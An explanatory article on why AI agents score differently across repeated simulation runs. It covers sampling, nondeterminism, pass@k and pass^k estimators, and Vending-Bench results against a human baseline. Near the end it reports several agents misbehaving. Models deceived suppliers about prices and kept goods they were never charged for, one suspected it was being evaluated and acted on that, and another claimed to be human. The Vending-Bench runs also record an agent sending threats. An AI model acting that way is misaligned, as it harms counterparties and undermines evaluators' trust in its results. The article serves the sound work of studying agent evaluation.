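# Peak and consistent performance of AI agents in repeated simulation runs, measured against a human baseline

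## Why the same agent gets different results in different runs

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software scans that text for commands (search these files, look up this order, send this email), carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which then writes the next command. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes this as a loop of model output, action and observation that repeats until the job ends. The surrounding software counts as part of the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that any test of an agent tests the model and software together.

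A task is one fixed problem with a starting situation, instructions and a scoring rule. In a simulated task, software imitates the situation, such as an airline's help desk or the small vending-machine business in Vending-Bench. A run, also called a trial, rollout or sample, is one complete attempt at the task. When the run ends, a grader scores it, usually by checking the state of the simulated world as well as the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

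Some graders return a pass or a fail, while others return a number, such as the money in the till. Here, a numeric score counts as a success if it reaches the human baseline, which is the score that people reach on the same task. This loses some information, since a run that beats the baseline by a dollar counts the same as a run that doubles it. An agent's success probability *p* is the long-run share of runs of one task in which it succeeds. It has to be estimated from the runs observed. Three successes in five runs suggest a *p* of about 0.6, but an agent with a *p* of 0.3 would produce the same result fairly often.

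### Three claims about one set of scores

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop five times and makes profits of $1,900, $420, $310, $240 and $180, and the human baseline is $500. (These figures are invented.) Does the agent match people?

| Claim | What the five runs give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It reached the baseline at least once | Best run: $1,900 | True |
| It reaches the baseline on average | Mean: $610 (derived) | True |
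| It reaches the baseline in nearly every run | One run in five | False |

Here, a single very good run puts the average above the baseline. If that run had ended at $900, the mean would drop to $410 and the claim about the average would fail too, although the agent would still have beaten the baseline once. An average can also mislead when one bad run pulls it below the baseline. Four runs at $520 and one at zero have a mean of $416, which is below the baseline even though only one run missed it.

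An agent's peak performance is its best result among several runs, so adding runs can raise it but not lower it. Succeeding in every run becomes harder as runs are added. Evaluators measure peak performance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and consistency with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. A headline such as "AI agent outperforms humans" could rest on any of the three claims in the table, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the individual runs.

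### Where the differences come from

The most obvious source of variation is random sampling. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service agent handling a refund request. The model assigns 63.7% to looking up the order, 20.2% to escalating the case, 14.2% to asking a clarifying question and 1.9% to refusing. The agent therefore starts with something other than the most likely action in 36.3% of runs (derived). A higher temperature setting makes less likely choices more common. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at 2. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

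Runs can differ even at temperature 0 because computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order of additions affects the result. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The discrepancies inside a language model are far smaller, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one has the higher score.

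Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, attributes the change in the order of additions between runs to batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the evaluator can't control. Many engineers instead blame graphics chips, whose cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the post reports that the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives exactly the same answer.

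The company measured the effect by sending a Qwen model (one of Alibaba's open models) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but they diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical.

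Computation can be made exactly repeatable, but it runs slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models, and users have to switch the feature on. Outputs still vary in ordinary use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that produce one text when run alone and another when run in a batch. Even exact repeatability would not settle how good an agent is, because an agent that always follows the same path will either always succeed or always fail at a given task, and the outcome may depend on a near-tie early in the run.

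The simulated world can also vary by chance. A shop simulation might draw the number of customers at random each day, or make a supplier late. The designer can repeat these draws in every run by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence. Results can still differ because the agent may order more stock in one run than in another, and so have full shelves on a busy Saturday in one run and empty shelves on the same Saturday in the other. In tasks that use live systems, a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout, as Hydari and Iqbal observe. They advise evaluators to freeze or record such inputs before calling two runs repeats of each other.

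Many simulations also include people, usually played by another language model. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential test of this kind, a model plays a customer whom the agent must serve within company policy. Because a model generates the customer's lines, they differ in each run. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus.

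The same agent can score differently depending on which model simulates the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks with seven different user models. Its mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. They ran each task only once per user model, so chance explains some of that gap, but a 15-point spread over this many tasks is too wide for chance to explain most of it. Some of the simulated users made mistakes. One gave its name and phone number at the start of the conversation, despite an instruction to wait until asked, which did part of the agent's work for it. Another claimed to have turned off its phone's airplane mode but had not. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used the older GPT-4o as the agent, also found that results were sensitive to the choice of user model.

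Swapping the user model can change results between evaluations, which an evaluator can avoid by using the same model throughout. Results still vary within a single evaluation because the user model also samples its words at random. Jain and Sandhu ran all seven user models at temperature 1. Graders can add variation too. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of graders that are language models, so the same finished run could receive two different scores.

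### How an early difference grows

A different word often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change the command an agent issues. That command then changes the input the model uses to write the next one.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) looked for the point where runs diverge. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and compared pairs of runs on the same issue token by token. For the model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal software frame, the median pair first differed at token 5, or 0.5% of the run's length. At temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, the median moved to token 56. For the model Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32. Scores still varied from run to run at temperature 0.

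One pair of runs shows how an early difference in wording can change the result. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Both runs used Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The narrower search led the first run to patch the wrong place, which broke the program, while the second run found the right place through its broader search and passed.

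A case like this shows that a trivial difference can decide the outcome, but not that most do, since two runs can word their reasoning differently and still take the same actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) therefore compares actions, over ten runs of each of 100 tasks with four models. By the second step, runs had diverged on about half of the tasks for Llama, Meta's open model, but on only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. By itself, agreement at step two predicted failure little better than chance. Bjarnason and colleagues' token counts are best read as the earliest point at which outcomes could start to differ.

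Longer runs probably vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues expect this because an early difference has more steps left to affect, but they infer it from how early runs split and did not test it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* provides some support, since tasks that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions (a correlation of 0.51), though task difficulty might cause both. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, suggests how large the effect could be. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The paper attributes this variation to early differences that compound, and finds the widest spreads on complex tasks that span several applications.

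Task difficulty also affects how much results vary. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that they vary most at the edge of an agent's ability, because every run finds the same good solution on easy tasks and fails in the same way on hopeless ones, while runs on tasks in between make partial progress in different directions. For pass-or-fail results, something close to this follows from arithmetic, since results can vary little when the success probability *p* is near 0 or 1. This complicates comparisons with people, because an agent whose typical score is close to the human baseline is the most likely to land on either side of it, and is also the agent people most want a verdict on.

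### Repeating one task, or running many tasks once

An evaluator who reports 50 successes in 100 runs may have run one task 100 times, or 100 tasks once each. Repeating one task gives a good estimate of *p*, the agent's probability of success, for that task but no information about any other. Running 100 tasks once each estimates the average of *p* across tasks, but leaves *p* for each individual task almost unknown. It might be 1 for half of the tasks and 0 for the rest, or 0.5 for all of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because it can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters to users, who can work around predictable failures but can't tell where random ones will occur.

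An agent's total score can stay nearly the same when it repeats a set of tasks, even if several individual results change. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on condensing an agent's working context, tested seven configurations twice each on the same 50 tasks. One configuration solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, but three tasks went from solved to failed and five from failed to solved. In six of the seven configurations, the total changed by only one to three tasks, while two to seven tasks changed in each direction. The seventh configuration's total rose from 17 to 25.

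Consistency, in this field, means how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task under the same conditions, while reliability means how dependably it succeeds. An agent that fails the same task ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent but unreliable. Five runs of a single simulated shop, like the invented runs above, can give a first impression of both, but only for that shop.

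## A worked case: the simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports an experiment much like the invented one. The experiment put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, gave each model five runs and compared the results with one person's. Ordering drinks, filling a machine and setting prices are each easy on their own. The experiment tested whether a model could keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

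### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. To earn money, it has to find wholesalers through a web search, email them an order, wait a few days for delivery, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It directs a second agent to do the tasks that would be physical in the real world, such as stocking the machine. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours.

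Several of the sources of chance described above are present in this simulation. The agent's own sampling is random, and a second model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the number of items that would sell at that price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. If a cola has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5 (invented figures), then raising the price by 10% to $2.20 would cut sales by 15% to 8.5 cans. The software then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products in the machine, adds random noise and rounds the result.

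The score is the agent's net worth at the end, calculated as its cash plus the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of any unsold stock. Spending $100 on cola therefore doesn't lower the score, but the agent can only get above $500 by selling goods at a profit.

For the human baseline, one person played for five hours through a chat window, with the same instructions and tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. The run covered 67 simulated days and ended with a net worth of $844.05.

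### Who beat the human, and how often

The published means and minimums, along with Backlund and Petersson's descriptions of individual runs, are enough to estimate how many runs beat the human.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended above $500 | Runs that beat the human (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 of 5 | 1 to 3 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 of 5 | 1 to 4 |
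| Human | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 of 1 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 2 of 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 1 of 5 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean was 2.6 times the human's score (derived). Only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500, so at most three can have beaten the human. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three that made money averaged about $3,375 (derived). Backlund and Petersson write that many Sonnet runs greatly outperformed the human, so probably two or three runs did. Despite the high average, someone who had given Sonnet the machine once would have had at least a two-in-five chance of losing money.

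OpenAI's o3-mini had a much lower mean, only 7% above the human's score (derived), but it made money in four of five runs. Those four runs averaged about $1,041 (derived). The mean and minimum are consistent with all four passing the human's $844, or with one very good run raising the average of three mediocre ones.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, beat the human in one of its five runs, although its mean of $571.85 was $272 below the human's score. Backlund and Petersson report that in four of the runs, the agent failed within days without selling anything. An agent that sells nothing can't end above its starting $500, and the lowest run ended at $476. Since the five results add up to $2,859.25, the remaining run must have ended between about $883 and $955 (derived).

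By the same arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku's best run can't have passed $811 and GPT-4o's can't have passed $615 (both derived), so neither beat the human in any run. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human on average, 473 against 344, but set its prices too low to make much profit. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are both listed as $273.70, so its entry probably rests on a single run, although the stated plan was five.

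Sonnet would have looked much less impressive if the score had been cash instead of net worth. In its best run, it kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had goods in storage, so much of its wealth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. Backlund and Petersson found the human and Sonnet about level on cash.

The worst-run column is also easy to misread. The human ranks first, but that minimum comes from a single run. Sonnet's minimum of $476 is higher than o3-mini's $369.05, but in that run Sonnet never managed to stock the machine and kept most of its money because it gave up early.

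### How the runs failed

The failures usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to stock the machine. The delivery often came later in the day, so the second agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. A person would probably have waited for the arrival email or checked again the next day, but the models looked for some other explanation and then acted on it, sometimes for the rest of the run.

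In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days long, the agent made this mistake and also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales ended the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. The software continued to prompt it, and it replied that the business was dead, but its last message, the 1,076th, was empty.

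Other models made the same error and reacted differently:

- In its worst run, o3-mini first tried to find someone who could fix the missing delivery. Later it began to write out its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and it did this for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.
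- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed, and it produced little of use for hundreds of messages. At around message 1,081, it noted that an old delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then tried again and made some sales.

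A small early difference could decide the result, as in the pair of coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared. Checking the storage room in the evening instead of the morning might have kept the business trading for months longer. That would explain why Flash's results fell into two groups, with one profitable run and four that ended almost at once, and why Sonnet's results were split in a similar way. A mean describes such results poorly because it can fall between the groups.

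The breakdowns do not seem to have been caused by the models' memory filling up. The models could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their own history and had to write notes to keep anything older, but sales did not consistently stop around the time this memory filled. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, while its sales continued until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its memory filled on day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also performed worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

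This is good evidence that a full memory was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence that a full memory did not contribute at all, because nine averages are few for a correlation, and sales stopped within a week after the memory filled for three of the Gemini models (derived). The variation between runs also limited what the experimenters could learn from changing the rules. GPT-4o mini sold slightly more when it started with $2,500 instead of $500, but its five runs varied too much to support a clear conclusion.

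### Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson wrote that they would consider their test solved once models combined high net worth with low variance between runs. Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. Every run lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal after making an offer, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent does get better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

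The headline score is the mean of five runs. As of late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 63 models (derived) with $15,514.70. The leaderboard table shows an unlabeled ± figure beside each mean. This could be the standard deviation, which describes how far a typical run falls from the mean, or the standard error, which describes how uncertain the mean is and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If it is the standard error, the standard deviation across five runs is 2.2 times the figure shown.

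| Model | Mean balance | Published ± | Standard deviation if the ± is a standard error (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 | $1,074 | about $2,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 | $2,094 | about $4,680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 | $1,181 | about $2,640 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343.21 | $373 | about $830 |

If the ± is a standard deviation, a Claude Opus 5 run that matched Astra's mean would be rare, about two standard deviations above Opus 5's own mean. If it is a standard error, the same run would be less than one standard deviation above that mean, and fairly ordinary. Andon Labs' leaderboard includes this measure of spread but omits individual results and the worst run, which the 2025 paper did report. Readers therefore can't work out from the table how many of Opus 5's runs passed $10,000.

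Results seem to vary less relative to their mean than they did in the first version. The five Sonnet runs of 2025 must have had a standard deviation of at least $1,580, or 71% of their mean (derived). For Opus 5, the most variable of the current top ten, the standard deviation is 19% or 42% of the mean, depending on what the ± stands for (derived). Some of the improvement may come from the new rules and scoring rather than better models.

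The leaderboard also lets readers switch from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, which for five runs is the fifth root of the five results multiplied together. Bad runs lower the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean. The invented shop above passed its $500 baseline on the ordinary mean, but its geometric mean is about $403 (derived), which is below the baseline.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports averages for three newer models: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The post attributes all of its averages to six runs per model, including the figures for Astra and Opus 5 that the leaderboard attributes to five. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than its predecessor Opus 5 (derived), but that is within the ±$2,094 given for Opus 5's mean, so chance could plausibly account for the drop. More runs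 would help to settle this, but one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra, so five Astra runs cost about $4,050 (derived).

These balances are not comparable with the human's $844.05 from the first version, because the simulation's length, suppliers and scoring have all changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times Astra's mean (derived).

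A final balance also shows little about how an agent earned the money. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, tries to correct this weakness of outcome scores by measuring separate parts of the work. Some of the money in Vending-Bench 2 comes from deceit, and the balance counts it like any other income. Andon Labs found that in one run Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for.

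Some agents also recognise the test. The Chinese technology article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after spending a year suspecting it was being evaluated. It recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. If a model learned about the test during training, averaging over more runs won't remove the effect, because every run starts with the same knowledge.

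### A real shop runs only once

Andon Labs based the added difficulties of Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real vending machines. The first was part of Project Vend, a 2025 partnership with Anthropic in which a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran the machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. At first it lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

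Project Vend amounts to a single run, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. The stock would be different, and employees who had talked the agent into a discount would already know that the trick works. The project uncovered a weakness that the first simulation did not test, because the simulated customers only bought things and never argued about the price. But one run is not enough to estimate how often Claudius would have lost money in such a shop.

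Other real shops don't fill that gap, because each is a different task. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where one agent ran the shop and a second acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs had installed seven machines at several AI and AI-adjacent companies by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), with one agent in charge at some locations and a group of agents at others.

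The newest and largest of these trials is Andon Market, a neighbourhood shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna and staffed by two human employees. Observer reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent for this single run therefore totals $270,000 over the lease (derived).

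## The arithmetic of at least once, on average and every time

Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the human in one of its five Vending-Bench runs, which suggests a success probability *p* of about 0.2 per run. An agent with *p* = 0.2 would beat the human at least once in 67% of five-run experiments, and in all five runs in about one experiment in 3,100 (both figures derived from *p*).

Both figures come from multiplying probabilities. If each run fails with probability 1 − p, and no run affects another, then k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case, at least one run succeeds. This gives the two measures:

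- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal *p*, the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless *p* is 0 or 1.

| Success probability p | Average successes in five runs | At least one success (pass@5) | Five successes (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 99.97% | 33% |
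| 0.95 | 4.75 | 99.99997% | 77% |

All figures here are derived. An agent that beats the human in half of its runs will almost certainly do so at least once in five runs, but almost certainly won't in all five. pass@5 hardly distinguishes this agent from one with a *p* of 0.8, because both score close to 100%. pass^5 clearly separates these two agents but hardly distinguishes a *p* of 0.2 from a *p* of 0.5.

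With ten runs, an agent needs a *p* of 0.067 for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and 0.933 for a 50% chance of succeeding in all ten (both derived). The claim that an agent reaches the baseline "in nearly every run" is looser than pass^k because it allows one failure in ten. With a *p* of 0.9, the chance of ten successes is 35%, while the chance of at least nine is 74% (both derived).

For a single task, pass@k and pass^k contain no information beyond *p*. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, argues that the measures only appear to compete, and that the usual disagreement is about which summary to report. The difference between them is more interesting when an evaluator averages over many tasks.

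### Where the two measures came from

pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model, and cited its earlier use by Kulal and colleagues (2019). Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 70.2% at least once.

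Counting the best of many attempts makes sense for code because automatic tests can identify a program that works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that already knows the tests chooses the best of k attempts. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when tests were used to choose among 100. Choosing the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, without using the tests, gave 44.5%. So only about 7 of the 40 percentage points gained were available without a way to recognise a correct answer (derived).

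Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench to measure how reliable agents are in jobs such as customer service. They associated pass@k with discovering solutions instead. The customer's request stays the same in every run of a task, but the conversation can vary, so pass^k measures whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time.

### When the result is a score

Many simulations return a score, such as profit, and the chance of reaching the baseline then depends on both the average and the spread of the scores. As an invented example, suppose an agent's profits follow a normal distribution with a mean of $400 and a standard deviation of $100, and the human baseline is $500. The baseline is one standard deviation above the agent's mean, so a single run would reach it 16% of the time. At least one of five runs would reach it 58% of the time, and at least one of ten 82%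 of the time. All five would reach it about once in 10,000 experiments.

The expected size of the best result also grows with the number of runs:

| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $400 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $456 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $516 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $554 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $651 |

All figures in this paragraph are derived. The agent falls short of the human's score in five runs out of six, but an evaluator who published only the best of five runs would, on average, place it slightly above the human. The expected worst of five is $284, as far below the mean as the expected best is above it. Each extra run raises the expected best by less than the one before, but if scores are normally distributed, the expected best has no upper limit.

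A wider spread makes an agent that is usually below the baseline more likely to reach it at least once. With a mean of $400, the agent has a 58% chance of reaching $500 at least once in five runs if the standard deviation is $100, but only an 11% chance if it is $50 (derived). An evaluator who looks only at peak performance will therefore prefer the more erratic of two agents with the same average. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the temperature. For one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

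A wide spread makes an agent that is usually above the baseline more likely to fall below it at least once. With a mean of $600 and a standard deviation of $100, the agent has a 58% chance of falling below the human baseline at least once in five runs (derived).

Comparing the best of several agent runs with a single human attempt also favours the agent when it and the person are equally good. If the person plays once, the agent plays five times, and all six scores come from the same distribution, each score is equally likely to be the highest. The agent therefore has the top score in five cases out of six, or 83% (derived). This holds for any distribution in which ties are rare.

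Real scores often don't follow a bell curve, and some of the Vending-Bench results fell into two groups. An agent that makes $2,000 in 20% of its runs and $250 in the rest (these figures are also invented) has a long-run mean of $600. That is above the $500 baseline, even though four runs in five fall below it.

In a five-run experiment with this agent, a single good run lifts the mean to $600. The mean therefore passes the baseline in the 67% of experiments with at least one good run, and is $250 in the other 33% (derived). For an agent like this, a five-run average above the baseline shows only that at least one run went well.

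A steadier agent might make $540 in 90% of its runs and nothing in the other 10%. Its mean of $486 is below the baseline, but it has a 59% chance of reaching the baseline in five out of five runs, against 0.03% for the erratic agent (derived). "On average" is ambiguous here because the erratic agent has the higher average score, while the steady one has the higher average success rate. An evaluator has to state which average a claim refers to.

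### Estimating from a limited number of runs

The arithmetic above assumes that *p* is known, but an evaluator knows only that c of n runs succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass^k replaces *p* with the observed success rate c/n, which gives (c/n)^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post that introduces the two measures, gives (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k.

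The plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average, because a lucky evaluation raises the estimate more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25, and the evaluator runs the task twice. The estimate is 1 if both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, 0.25 if only one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 if neither does, which happens the remaining quarter of the time. The average of these estimates is 0.375 (derived), 50% above the true value.

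Chen and colleagues for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues for pass^k, use estimates that are right on average:

- estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it equals zero when k is larger than n. The method takes every possible group of k observed runs and counts the groups with at least one success, or those with only successes.

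If three of five runs succeed and k = 2, the five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of these pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30% and the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. The plug-in method uses the 60% success rate directly and gives 0.6² = 36% for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace the difference to reused runs. The plug-in method in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can draw the same successful run twice and count it as two successes. In the example, there are 25 ordered pairs of runs, and nine of them give two successes, but three of those nine pair a successful run with itself. Removing all five self-pairs leaves 20 pairs, of which six give two successes. This is the 30% that the other method gives. Two separate runs both succeed with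 probability p², so an average over such pairs has the right expected value.

For pass@k, reusing runs has the opposite effect, and the plug-in estimate is too low. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate was still too low even when n was more than five times k. They also warn that results can appear to improve just because the evaluator took more samples. If two laboratories tested the same model, one with 100 attempts per problem and the other with 200, the second would tend to report a higher pass@100.

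The choice of method hardly matters when n is much larger than k. In the blog post's example, with 70 successes in 100 runs and k = 3, the plug-in estimate is 34.3% and the unbiased estimate is 33.9% (derived). The choice matters a great deal when k is close to n. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 is 16.8%, while the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs consists entirely of successes (both derived).

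Neither figure is very reliable. The next table shows the estimate each method would give for each possible result of ten runs, and how often each result would occur if *p* were 0.8 (a true pass^8 of 16.8%).

| Successes in ten runs | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 | How often this occurs if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 5.8% or less | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 30% |
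| 9 | 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 11% |

All figures in this paragraph are derived. One more success raises the unbiased estimate from 2% to 20%, and another raises it to 100%. Over many repetitions of the ten-run evaluation, the unbiased estimate averages the true 16.8%, while the plug-in estimate averages 28.7%. But the standard error, the typical distance of a single estimate from that method's own average, is about 30 percentage points for both, so even the unbiased estimate can be badly wrong in any one evaluation.

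If *p* really is 0.8 and the evaluator sees eight successes in ten runs, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the unbiased one is far too low. But the evaluator can't know that *p* is 0.8. An agent with a *p* of 0.6 gets eight successes in ten runs 12% of the time, and one with a *p* of 0.9 does so 19% of the time. Their true values of pass^8 are 1.7% and 43% (all derived).

The 45 groups also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because any two groups of eight from the same ten runs share at least six runs. Milletarì and Kundu use this overlap to calculate the exact variance (the square of the standard error) of the unbiased estimate. For each possible r, they multiply the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs by p^(2k − r) − p^(2k), then add up the products. For ten runs, a k of 8 and a p of 0.8, almost all of the variance comes from pairs of groups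 that share six or seven runs.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that write code, recommends that n be at least two to four times k when estimating pass@k. By this rule of thumb, a k of 8 would need at least 16 to 32 runs. But the rule assumes that the evaluator averages over a large set of problems, where errors in different problems partly cancel. On a set of 974 problems, the paper puts the worst-case margin of error at 2 percentage points or less. For an evaluator with only one simulation, the same worst case could be as much as 62 points (derived).

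Five runs form one group of five, so the estimates of pass@5 and pass^5 can only be 0% or 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one of its five runs, so its estimated pass@5 is 100%. Its estimated pass@2 is 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs include the successful run (both figures are derived). For every k up to five, five failures give an estimated pass@k of 0% and five successes give an estimated pass^k of 100%. Milletarì and Kundu caution that such results don't establish a true *p* of 0 or 1, even though the usual standard error is then zero.

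### Tasks of unequal difficulty

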